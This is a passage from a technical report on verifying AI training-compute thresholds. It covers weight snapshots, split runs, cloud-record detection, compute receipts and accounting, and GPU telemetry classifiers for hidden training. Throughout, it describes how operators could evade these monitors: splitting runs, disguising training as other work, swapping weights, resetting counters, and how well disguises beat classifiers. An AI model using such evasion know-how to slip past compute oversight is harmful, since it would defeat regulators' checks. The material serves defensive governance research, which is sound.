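Even with secure firmware, the chip needs a way to identify which part of its memory holds the weights, because different training programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory, so that the verifier can work out the location later, or having a trusted server approve each program before it runs. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could disguise the weights as other data. They propose checking for this by tracking how data moves between chips, because training repeatedly combines weight updates across the cluster.

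Finally, each snapshot can delay the whole training run, because the chips work in step and the others may have to wait when one freezes. At f = 0.1, the example fleet of 25,000 chips would take 2,500 snapshots a day, or one every 35 seconds. If each held up the whole fleet for one second, the run would lose 2.9% of its time. At one snapshot per chip per day, it would lose 29%. The one-second pause is only an illustration, as Shavit did not measure the delay, but the loss rises in proportion to the snapshot rate while the benefit soon levels off. A central server could have all the chips take their snapshots together, which would reduce 2,500 interruptions a day to one every ten days, but the operator could swap the weights before passing on the server's signal.

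### Fake transcripts and missing prototypes

Equation 1 gives the probability of finding a snapshot, but the verifier must then detect any false transcript the operator provides to explain it. The operator could claim, for example, that the logged weights were the random starting values of a new model. If the verifier's tests exposed only half of false transcripts, a 90% chance of finding a snapshot would become a 45% chance of proving the violation.

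Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, and small hardware differences make even two identical runs diverge. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method in which a verifier repeats selected segments and accepts small deviations. Other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. One possible defence is for the developer to log a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. It is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

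Later work has improved parts of the scheme. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment of a transcript, alongside older checks for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error. But it assumes that the developer gives the verifier the full transcript, which few companies would do without further protection for their secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists randomness in training, trustworthy neutral computers and methods that scale to the largest models as unsolved. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to know whether a given transcript is the only one that could have produced the logged weights.

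Drift may be easier to solve for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly on Nvidia hardware without slowing the original work, if the operator records certain details and avoids one class of operations. That result doesn't extend to training. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the repeated segments, but *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes proofs of the training computation that work only for tiny models. Its own method also relies on random sampling.

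Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that logging weights on chips would take one to five years to develop, and thought it worth trying even on existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed Shavit's scheme as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The nearest experiments measure signals other than weights. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), for instance, tests whether delays and memory behaviour reveal that a chip is busy. The figure of one snapshot in ten days is therefore based only on probability theory, and nobody has yet published a measurement of the overhead such snapshots would add to a real training run.

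## Runs split over time: what dates can and cannot show

Weight snapshots could show which model a chip was training, but no chip takes them yet, so this section considers how much a verifier could learn about a split run from operation counts and dates alone.

Suppose the developer splits the example run into three 30-day parts, and the fleet of 25,000 chips serves customers for 30 days after each of the first two. Each part takes 3.9×10^25 FLOP, so the total is still 1.17×10^26 FLOP, but the developer needs 150 days instead of 90 to finish the model.

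### What the records show

Much depends on how busy the customers keep the chips. In the table, the chips run inference at either 60% of their peak speed, the same as in training, or 20%. The fleet is idle before and after the 150 days.

| Record | Inference at 60% (FLOP) | Inference at 20% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime counter, read at the start and end | 1.94×10^26 | 1.43×10^26 |
| 30-day bins that begin with the run | 3.9×10^25 in all five | 3.9×10^25 in training months, 1.3×10^25 in inference months |
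| 30-day bins that begin 15 days earlier | 3.9×10^25 in the four middle bins | 2.6×10^25 in the four middle bins |
| 7-day bins | 9.1×10^24 in every full week | 9.1×10^24 in training weeks, 3.0×10^24 in inference weeks |

The lifetime counter includes all three parts, so spreading the work over time doesn't hide it. But the counter adds them to the customers' work and doesn't show how many models the fleet trained.

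If inference uses as much compute per day as training, the bins don't show which was running. Every full bin holds the same amount per day, whatever its width, and the fleet appears to have worked without a break for five months. Any 90 consecutive days contain 1.17×10^26 FLOP, including days 31 to 120, when the fleet trained for only one month out of three.

Lighter inference leaves a visible dip if the bins are narrow enough. Monthly bins that begin halfway through a part hide the dip completely, because each middle bin contains 15 days of training and 15 of inference. To guarantee that at least one bin falls wholly inside a pause, wherever the boundaries lie, the bins must be no wider than half the pause, which is 15 days in this example.

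Even a clear dip is weak evidence, because a fleet may slow down between unrelated projects or during repairs. Workload classification might show that the chips switched from training to inference, but its accuracy depends on the measurements and on how hard the operator tries to disguise the workload.

### Reporting rules with a time window

With a binned history, a verifier can add up any series of consecutive bins, which is useful if a reporting rule covers a fixed period. For example, a rolling 90-day sum would catch an unbroken 90-day run that began in the middle of one calendar quarter and ended in the middle of the next. A rule based on calendar quarters would miss that run, because each quarter would contain only 5.8×10^25 FLOP.

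A rolling sum doesn't catch the split run, however. A rule might require a report when a developer does more than 10^26 FLOP of training in any 90 days. No 90-day period contains more than two of the three parts, or 7.8×10^25 FLOP, so the developer would never have to report. A 150-day window would include all three, but the developer could avoid that too by pausing for longer. In general, a rule like this permits an unlimited total over time, as long as the developer stays below the threshold in every window. At 10^26 FLOP per 90 days, that allows about 4×10^26 FLOP a year.

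If the rule counted all work instead of only training, any fleet of this size running at 60% utilization would reach 10^26 FLOP in 78 days and have to report, even if it only served customers.

Time windows are appealing because some training has no clear beginning or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers who update a model continuously notify the regulator when they commit to training that they expect to cross the threshold within a defined period. This would work as a trigger for early notice, but as the only trigger it would reward developers for training more slowly. For a model that several providers train in turn, Erben and colleagues recommend adding the later compute to the original total, without a time limit. California's law does the same. The verifier must then know that the later training belongs to the same model.

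### One model or three

Operation counts can't establish that the three parts belong to one training run. A chip does the same number of multiplications whether it continues training an old model or begins a new one of the same size. If the developer says that the three parts produced three separate models, the verifier would expect the same record, down to the second, as for one model trained in three parts.

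There are five ways to assign the three parts to models. All three may belong to one model, any two may belong to one model and the third to another (three ways), or each may belong to its own model. The largest model took 1.17×10^26 FLOP in the first case, 7.8×10^25 if two parts belong together, and 3.9×10^25 if all three are separate. Only the first case crosses the American threshold. Each part alone crosses the European threshold of 10^25, so splitting the run this way doesn't keep any of the models below it.

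A developer who pauses training has to save the model's weights and load them again to continue. Evidence that links the parts of a split run must therefore concern the weights or the data that moved between computers. Shavit's weight snapshots could provide this evidence, as long as every new run had to begin from verifiably random weights. Other proposals use cloud companies' records or attach the compute count to the weights.

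### Searching cloud records for split runs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose detecting split runs using information that cloud companies mostly already have. Their term "compute structuring" comes from finance, where criminals divide a large transfer into amounts too small for banks to report. They consider sequential workloads, in which each part continues from the last one's weights, and disaggregated workloads, in which parts run at the same time in different places and exchange updates. A developer might also disguise training as another workload, such as inference or a weather simulation.

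The proposal rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They can report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names.
- Developers want to finish a new frontier model within about 18 months, although a typical run takes about 100 days.

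The last assumption sets the standard for success. Seferis and Fist call the result "effectively safe" if detection forces a violator to take three years or more, because the frontier will have moved on and regulators will have had time to react. They don't claim to stop a patient developer forever. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 1.17×10^26 FLOP at the start of the three years would take 4.3×10^24 by the end. The violator's model would be far behind the frontier, but other developers could match it with a run well below the threshold. Seferis and Fist therefore want experts to review the thresholds regularly.

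Seferis and Fist's method first sorts jobs by checking each job's total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between its computers against a limit for each. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. Any other job is "potentially training" if it exceeds some of the limits and "non-training" if it exceeds none. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the small parts of a split run would be missed before anyone added them up. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24.

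A second algorithm then adds up the compute of one customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another. It marks the customer for inspection if the combined compute reaches the legal threshold or the combined compute per second reaches a rate limit. It also adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. A final check combines sequential and simultaneous jobs.

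The rate limit removes the weakness of a fixed window. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model below it takes three to four years. For 10^26 FLOP and three years, the limit comes to

10^26 / (3 × 365 × 86,400) ≈ 1.06×10^18 FLOP per second.

The example fleet performs 1.5×10^19 FLOP per second, about 14 times the limit. It would exceed the limit during the first part of the run, before there were any other parts to add to it. To stay below the limit, the developer would have to stretch the whole run over three and a half years. Monthly bins are enough for this test, since a verifier could look for months with more than 2.7×10^24 FLOP, an amount the fleet performs in just over two days.

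The low limit also causes false alarms. About 1,760 of the example chips reach it at 60% utilization, and the months of inference exceed it as easily as the months of training. The algorithm would therefore mark the fleet's operator for inspection even if the operator had never trained a model. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to trigger them. Their method selects companies to inspect, and the inspectors would still have to find out whether the three parts belong to one model.

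Chip records could improve one input to the sorting step, the number of operations in a job. The step uses theoretical operations, calculated as the chips' peak speed multiplied by the job's duration. For two 30-day parts of the example run, that gives 1.3×10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold, although the fleet performed only 7.8×10^25. Counters would give the actual number and avoid a false alarm from the compute test, but the rate test would still flag the customer.

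#### Parts in different hands

The second algorithm takes a single customer's jobs as input. If different companies rented the chips for the three parts, a cloud provider would have to know that the companies were connected. Erben and colleagues suggest that identity checks could cover a customer's corporate structure and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control it. A chip's record contains no customer names, so a verifier would need the cloud provider's rental records to match the record to a customer.

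Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company's reports are also less reliable when it works closely with the developer or is itself the developer. They add that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need other governments to cooperate. Seferis and Fist also see the division between jurisdictions as the main obstacle to shared reporting.

#### Parts that run at the same time

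For disaggregated runs, the method depends on network traffic. Computers that train one model together normally exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of 500, but those experiments used models with at most a billion parameters and four servers with eight H100 chips each. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a frontier model with large, regular exchanges that a cloud company could detect.

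They concede that the method fails if the parts can train almost independently. Some models consist of many "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the input. Researchers have trained small experts separately and then combined them with some further training, but nobody knows whether this works for frontier models. If it does, there would be little traffic between the parts to detect. The problem would be worse if a developer could split the run into a hundred equal parts, because each would look more like an ordinary job. Seferis and Fist say that regulators might then need evidence from the hardware itself.

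A sequential run needs even less communication, since the developer has to move the weights only once per pause. The method is to treat all of a customer's successive jobs as possibly one run, without checking for that transfer.

Seferis and Fist support their claims by reasoning about each case and did not test them on cloud records. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Their argument about masking is the strongest, because fake activity can add operations and traffic to a job but can't remove those that training needs. It is unknown how many innocent customers the method would flag.

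### A count that travels with the weights

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes receipts that record how much computation went into a result, which would connect the parts of a split run. Secure processors would pass the receipts on with the weights and with each gradient (the adjustment calculated in a training step), adding their own computation to the total.

In the split run, the weights would carry a count of 3.9×10^25 FLOP at the end of the first part. The month of inference would add nothing to it, because inference doesn't change the weights. When training resumed, the count would continue from there, reaching 7.8×10^25 after the second part and 1.17×10^26 after the third. The count would be the same however long the pauses lasted and whether or not the parts ran on the same chips, as long as all the chips supported receipts.

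Adding up receipts is harder than adding up counters. Suppose two chips start from the same weights, whose receipt shows 100 units of compute, and each does 10 more units before they combine their results. Adding the two receipts gives 110 + 110 = 220, but the model has used only 120, because both receipts include the original 100. To avoid this double counting, the processors must record where each contribution came from. Large training runs combine results from thousands of chips at every step, so this record could become complicated.

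The chain also has a weak point where outside data enters. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a developer who claims that one large run was several unrelated ones. If partly trained weights could re-enter the system as ordinary data, their compute count would restart at zero. The paper proposes logging outside data and delaying it by months. In its example, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need ten restarts and take at least 30 months.

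At that rate, the example run's two restarts would add six months to its three months of training. Nine months is about the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, so the delay might not deter this developer. The 30-month run would take well over the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a frontier model. The delay works best against runs far above the threshold, because they need more restarts.

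A delay also requires a trustworthy clock, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists accurate timekeeping among its design requirements. Here the verifier needs a date for each piece of outside data but doesn't need a history of how busy the chip was. An error of a few hours in a date would hardly matter when the delay lasts months.

Receipts would take years to introduce. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that new chips with the necessary parts built in would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began the work. Adding a separate processor to existing chips could be faster, but an operator could disconnect that processor more easily.

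### Accounting for the work

Compute accounting, which looks for work that the declared jobs don't explain, needs less new hardware than receipts. Let C₀ and C₁ be the fleet's counter totals at the start and end of a period, and M the operations that the verified jobs needed. The unexplained work is

U = C₁ − C₀ − r·M,

where r is the number of operations the chips may perform for each one that a job needs. If they never repeat a calculation, r is 1.

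Scher and Thiergart explain why r matters. An operator might declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5×10^25 because they recomputed results to save memory. With r = 1, the verifier would find 5×10^24 FLOP unexplained, although the operator had hidden nothing. If the example run involved the same proportion of recomputation, its declared total would be 7.8×10^25, and the unexplained compute would be as large as one of the run's three parts.

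The verifier could set r at 1.5 to avoid this false alarm. But an operator whose chips repeated fewer operations than this allows could use the difference for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to keep r within a set limit. They warn that a limit of 1, which would ban recomputation, would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the two months of customer work would be easier to account for than the training.

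If the chips have no secure meter, the verifier can account for chip-hours instead. Baker and colleagues would divide a job's declared operations by the number an efficient chip could do in an hour. This can make an honest but inefficient operator look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 60% utilization and the operator achieves 40%, a third of the chip-hours remain unexplained. A counter avoids this problem because it records the operations the chips did.

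Compute accounting catches work that the operator leaves out, but it doesn't expose every split run. If the developer declares the three parts as separate models and reports the correct compute for each, U is zero. To detect a false claim that the parts are unrelated, the verifier also has to examine the jobs themselves and check that each declared run began from random weights.

#### How unexplained work builds up

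No verifier will be able to explain all of a fleet's work. If the operator can account for 90% of it each month, the remaining 10% is 3.9×10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A single model trained with that remainder every month would pass the threshold in about 25 months. The table gives the corresponding times for other shares and for a fleet of 100,000 chips at the same utilization.

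| Unexplained share | 25,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in | 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 51 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 25 months | 6 months |
| One third | 8 months | 2 months |

A verifier who forgave 10% in unexplained work at the end of each month would never notice. The verifier has to carry the unexplained work over from one month to the next, and a long-run total is more useful for this than narrow bins. Bins can show when the unexplained work happened and which declared jobs were running at the time. Nuclear inspectors, who keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium, also have to watch for both gradual and abrupt losses.

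The time limits that Seferis and Fist use can help set a target for how much of a fleet's work its operator must account for. To keep the example fleet's unexplained work below 10^26 FLOP for 18 months, the operator must account for at least 86% of the fleet's total work. For three years, the operator must account for at least 93%. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need 96.5% for 18 months and 98% for three years.

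Current estimates of training compute are too rough for this. Erben and colleagues say that estimates based on the hardware and on the model's parameters can differ by up to a factor of two. They suggest that regulators treat a difference of more than tenfold as a sign of misreporting. Such a check might catch a developer who invented a number, but the whole example run could fit within the margin and go unnoticed.

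Restricting the connections between chips could make precise accounts less necessary. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. The slow links would be enough to send text to customers but not to exchange training updates. At 60% utilization, one group of 128 would need 41 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Passing the weights from group to group wouldn't shorten this, since only one group would be working on the model at a time. The verifier could therefore exclude these chips without knowing which jobs they ran or how much they recomputed. This argument would fail if developers learned to train large models with very little communication, and Seferis and Fist's method would also fail in that case.

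### Whether totals are worth checking

An agreement between rival states might restrict the data a model learns from, require its reasoning to be readable, or prohibit certain uses. Two fleets could perform the same number of operations, split the same way between training and inference, while only one complied. The objection is that aggregate figures provide too little evidence of compliance, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual jobs, in a form the operator can't replace later.

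The objection is right about rules of that kind, and it applies to a one-second bin as much as to a lifetime total. But a compute threshold limits quantity, and a total can show that a fleet didn't break it. Baker and colleagues argue that if declared jobs account for a high enough share of a fleet's work, those chips can't have had a large undeclared use.

In the busy version of the split run, the fleet performs 1.94×10^26 FLOP over 150 days. If the verifier can confirm that at least 9.4×10^25 FLOP, slightly less than half of the total, went to inference or to separate, smaller models, the rest can't contain a run above 10^26 FLOP, however the developer divided it. Over a full year at the same pace, the verifier would have to confirm 79% of the total, because the fleet does more work while the threshold stays the same.

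## Experiments: what second-by-second GPU readings reveal

To confirm that half of a fleet's work was inference, a verifier has to tell inference from training, and operation counts alone aren't enough to do that. Most experiments on this question use GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common kind of AI chip, and read their power draw, memory use and temperature at least once a second. Applying the results to hourly or weekly operation counts therefore requires some extrapolation.

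### Training, inference and everything else

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report the most direct test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they read nine measurements: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Nvidia's management software supplies all nine on its GPUs without noticeably slowing the work, but none of them is a count of operations.

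Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs of, by their count, 162 different workloads on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

They cut each record into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features per window. Many features were averages and measures of spread. Others described timing, such as periodicity (whether a pattern repeats) and autocorrelation (how closely a reading resembles one taken some seconds earlier). A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly on runs excluded from its own training data. It identified 98.9% of the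 training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% per window is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that ran only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and the example fleet of 25,000 chips would set off about 2.2 million. Rahman and Tajdari's error rates imply that more than half of their windows came from training. If only 1% of windows came from training, about three in four alarms would be false. A verifier would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone, and even that would fail if the classifier consistently misclassified a particular inference program as training.

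The classifier did less well in some harder tests:

| What the classifier had not seen before | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% |
| The GPU model, after learning from the other eight | 99.4% to 100% |
| A data-centre GPU, after learning from one other data-centre model | Above 90% |
| A data-centre GPU, after learning from one consumer model | Often below 50% |
| The disguise, when the evader did not know the classifier | 59% to 100%, with an average of 95.2% |
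| The disguise, when the evader had studied an earlier classifier | 43% and 87% for two families of disguise |

Unfamiliar hardware is therefore a serious problem only for a verifier with narrow training data. The second row looks even better than the first, perhaps because the classifier had seen many of the same programs on other chips.

### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to make training look like other work, then retrained the classifier on the results. New disguises often worked at first. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads missed one of them completely and caught others every time. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise in every run.

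A real evader would use a disguise that the verifier had no examples of, so the last two rows of the table are more relevant. They also show how much an evader gains from studying the classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but states that agree to monitor each other would probably want to inspect the software first.

The classifier did better on training spread over several GPUs, which is the more important case for frontier training. It caught at least 99.6% of these disguised runs, even when it had no examples of the disguise. However, the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari did not test evaders who write their own low-level GPU code, or chips from other manufacturers.

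A second meter, placed at the wall socket, can help detect some disguises. On a desktop computer, some disguises made the rest of the machine work harder, which the GPU's own readings didn't show. For these, the wall meter recorded 180 to 230 watts beyond the GPU's draw, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

### How long to watch and how often to measure

Rahman and Tajdari also varied how many seconds of readings the classifier used for each classification. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second windows, and between 98.2% and 99.0% for all windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. The readings were always one second apart, so the comparison shows how quickly a verifier could get an alarm, but not how well the classifier would work with readings a minute or an hour apart.

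Nobody seems to have published a test of that. Rahman and Tajdari list other sampling rates as future work, and their existing data could be used to answer only part of the question. Their 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average, so only a few can have lasted long enough to fill one hourly bin.

Hourly bins are likely to do badly because they hide the power swings of large-scale training. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Suppose one chip alternates between 700 and 500 watts every half second while another draws a steady 600 watts. Both use 0.6 kilowatt-hours in an hour, so their hourly records are identical. An hourly count of operations would have the same problem, since it wouldn't show whether the chip worked steadily or in bursts.

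The loss can be calculated. If a meter averages over τ seconds, it multiplies the size of a smooth cycle with frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

For a cycle that repeats 0.9 times a second, this gives the following values.

| Averaging time | Share of the swing that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% |
| 1 second | 11% |
| 1 minute | At most 0.6% |
| 1 hour | At most 0.01% |

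*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) appears to be the only paper to state a minimum sampling rate. Its method detects the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole data centre and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. This requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With such readings, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false alarm rate. The power data were simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm can also trigger detections.

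Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Watching for longer made up for the weak evidence in each observation, but the meter had to sample at full speed all day.

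Rahman and Tajdari took only one reading a second, which is too slow to follow a one-second cycle. Their classifier must have relied on slower patterns and on the levels of power and memory use. With a five-second window, it couldn't compare readings five or more seconds apart, yet its accuracy barely fell. This suggests that the levels carry much of the information, some of which an hourly average would preserve.

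Other results in the same study are evidence against relying on absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100, and in about 35% of them the number of operations per unit of data moved from memory fell within the range typical of training. The version of their classifier that they propose for actual use therefore separates training from inference by the shape and timing of the signal rather than its absolute levels. Hourly bins would remove the second-by-second patterns needed for this step.

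Rahman and Tajdari don't rank their features by importance, but an earlier study of similar readings does. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that two of the three most useful quantities were the variance of GPU utilization and the variance of power draw within a minute. The variance within a bin can't be calculated if the bin stores only a sum.

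### Gaps in the built-in power sensors

Frequent readings can still miss much of what a chip does. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked some against an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second. They found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 averages power over 25 milliseconds and skips the next 75, so it measures power only a quarter of the time.

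If a chip draws 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and 100 watts for the next 75, it averages 250 watts, but the sensor could report anything from 100 to 700 watts, depending on which part of the cycle it measures. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. Adding short delays to the load, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%.

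The sensors also have a calibration error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, while Nvidia's documentation gives 5 watts. These errors may partly cancel across a large fleet, but if they were all in the same direction, a verifier who estimated compute from power would be off by 5.9×10^24 FLOP for the example run. Daily bins from an operation counter leave less than half that uncertainty.

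According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), the sensor on Nvidia's GPUs provides only about ten new values a second, so software that reads it a hundred times a second mostly gets repeats. On the H100, the default reading is also an average over the past second, which would hide most of the training rhythm, as the table of averaging times shows. A verifier would have to request the separate "instant" reading instead.

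A lifetime counter doesn't have these gaps, because it counts every operation as the chip performs it. Gaps appear when software samples a changing quantity, such as power, and treats the samples as covering the whole period. Before relying on a record, a verifier therefore needs to know how continuously the device measures as well as how often it reports.

### Tests that don't rely on the chip's own readings

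Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the operator can't forge the measurements. Preventing forgery would require hardware that protects the readings on the chip, signs them before they reach the verifier, and runs only approved monitoring software. The tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* don't need such hardware because they are designed for cases where neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted. The verifier sends the GPU a calculation and times the answer, which arrives later if the chip is busy with other work.

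One test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data off the chip to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The test hardly affects power use or speed, but it takes up most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip. Other tests keep the GPU calculating continuously, which raises power use and slows the customer's work.

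Running a language model on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But the experiments used only models that were answering requests, so they don't show whether training would affect the delays differently. They also provide no error rates. A late answer indicates that the chip was busy at that moment, but not how many operations it performed. Late answers could still expose a false record, for instance if a chip answered slowly all week while its lifetime counter didn't increase.

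### What the same readings reveal about customers

Tang and colleagues' experiment shows how much an observer could learn about a customer. They wanted to help data centres run more efficiently, so they recorded 3,430 training jobs on a university cluster and tried to identify which of 26 neural network architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) each job was training. They used one minute of data per GPU, with seven measurements taken about nine times a second. Rahman and Tajdari's nine measurements include most of these seven.

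Given one minute of readings from the middle of a job, the best classifier named the right architecture 93% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Accuracy from the first minute was only 83%, probably because programs look alike while they load data. The classifier reached 93% using just 28 numbers, calculated from the minute's 3,780 readings, that described how much the seven measurements varied and how they moved together. Even a very small record can therefore reveal a customer's model architecture, depending on what it summarises.

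The 93% may overstate the risk. The classifier had to choose among 26 architectures it already knew, whereas a competitor would also meet unfamiliar ones. A single job could also produce records from several GPUs, and Tang and colleagues do not report keeping those records together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't keep them together, some test records may have closely resembled ones the classifier had trained on.

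Even so, the result weakens Rahman and Tajdari's claim that their method preserves privacy because it never reads a model's weights, training data or settings. Similar measurements were enough for Tang and colleagues to identify the architecture. Rahman and Tajdari also cite researchers who worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

The problem appears on AMD's MI300X chip as well as on Nvidia's chips. *Minos* (2026) includes MI300X power traces that differ clearly between two programs. A language model answering requests produced power spikes throughout, while a scientific program left the chip nearly idle between occasional large bursts.

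Hourly operation counts would probably not identify an architecture, since they contain none of the rapid variation that Tang and colleagues used. They would still show roughly when jobs started and stopped, but nobody seems to have tested what else an observer could infer from them. A power meter for a whole data centre may reveal less about each customer, because it measures all customers' power use together.

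### When a running total becomes a detailed history

A lifetime counter, which stores a single number, is the most private of the three records only if nobody can read it very often. Many Intel processors keep a running total of the energy they have used. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* explains that the total updates about once a millisecond and that software can read it at any frequency. A program that reads it often enough can therefore build a history with bins about a millisecond wide, although the processor stores only the latest total.

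From 2013, Linux could make this total available to any logged-in user. In 2020, PLATYPUS showed that such energy readings could reveal secret data that other programs were processing. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-8694* (2020) credits Moritz Lipp, Michael Schwarz and five colleagues with finding that Linux did not properly restrict access. Intel announced its fixes on 10 November in a security advisory, *2020.2 IPU* (2020).

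One fix changed Linux so that, by default, only the system administrator can read the total. This wasn't enough to protect secure enclaves, which are areas of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the administrator. On machines that use enclaves, Intel changed the reported values, and since 2021 it has done so by adding random noise. The noise typically alters a reading over one second by less than 2%, and a reading over a tenth of a second by 5% to 15%.

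The same approach could suit an operation counter, because noise that hides what happens within a second would barely affect a verifier's measurement of compute over weeks. A simpler option is to have the chip publish its total only once a day, so that anyone reading the counter would get only daily snapshots, however often they read it.

Adding noise or reporting only daily totals would remove the detail that workload classification needs. The data centre could instead keep the second-by-second readings on site, run the classifier there, and send the verifier only the results and the daily operation counts. This would require the protected hardware and software that Rahman and Tajdari describe, since an operator who could alter the classifier could make it label every job as inference. Somebody would also have to keep the original readings for a while, so that an operator could use them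 to show that an alarm was false.

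## Meters in use: what chips and clouds already record, and how often

Data centres already collect many of the readings used in these experiments, mostly to find faults, allocate chips among users and bill them. Nobody designed these records to check compute thresholds, but some resemble lifetime counters, snapshots or binned histories. How useful they are to a verifier depends on what they count, how often they update, how long they last, and who can read or erase them.

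### Nvidia's records

Nvidia's driver, the program a computer uses to control its GPUs, keeps several records. DCGM, the company's monitoring software for data centres, can keep others for longer.

| Record | What it counts | Time resolution | How long it lasts | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy total | Millijoules used by the GPU | One running total | Until the driver reloads | Anyone able to reload the driver |
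| Driver time | Seconds with the driver loaded | One running total | Probably across reloads | No documented reset |
| Recent samples | Power, busy time, clock speed | Fractions of a second to seconds | Until the buffer no longer holds them | Anyone able to reload the driver |
| Process accounting | GPU use by each program | One entry per program | Until newer entries replace it | An administrator |
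| DCGM job statistics | GPU use by each named job | Chosen by the operator | Chosen by the operator | The operator |

The energy total is the closest of these to a lifetime counter. According to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, it gives the energy a GPU has used since the driver was last reloaded. If the operator of the example fleet reloaded the driver halfway through the 90-day run, a reading at the end would cover only the last 45 days. Energy is also only a rough guide to the number of operations.

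Snapshots kept outside the data centre would make such resets easier to notice, because a running total should never fall. Suppose a verifier reads the total every week and the chip draws steady power. After the second reading, a reset would always show up as a drop, since the chip couldn't use two weeks' worth of energy in the week before the next reading. The verifier would still have to estimate how much energy the chip used between the last reading and the reset.

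Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) describes another running total, the number of seconds a GPU has had the driver loaded. Nvidia provides it on products with an infoROM, a small data store in the board's flash memory, so the total probably survives a reload. It counts idle and busy seconds equally, so it gives a verifier only an upper limit on the compute a chip could have done. A chip with the example fleet's peak speed can do at most 7.8×10^21 FLOP in 90 days of driver time.

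Administrators can use Nvidia's command-line tool to reset a GPU's cumulative count of memory errors on older chips, but not on the A100's generation or later ones. A secure meter would need much stronger protection than the lack of a reset command, because an owner might attack the firmware or the memory that holds the count.

#### What "utilization" means

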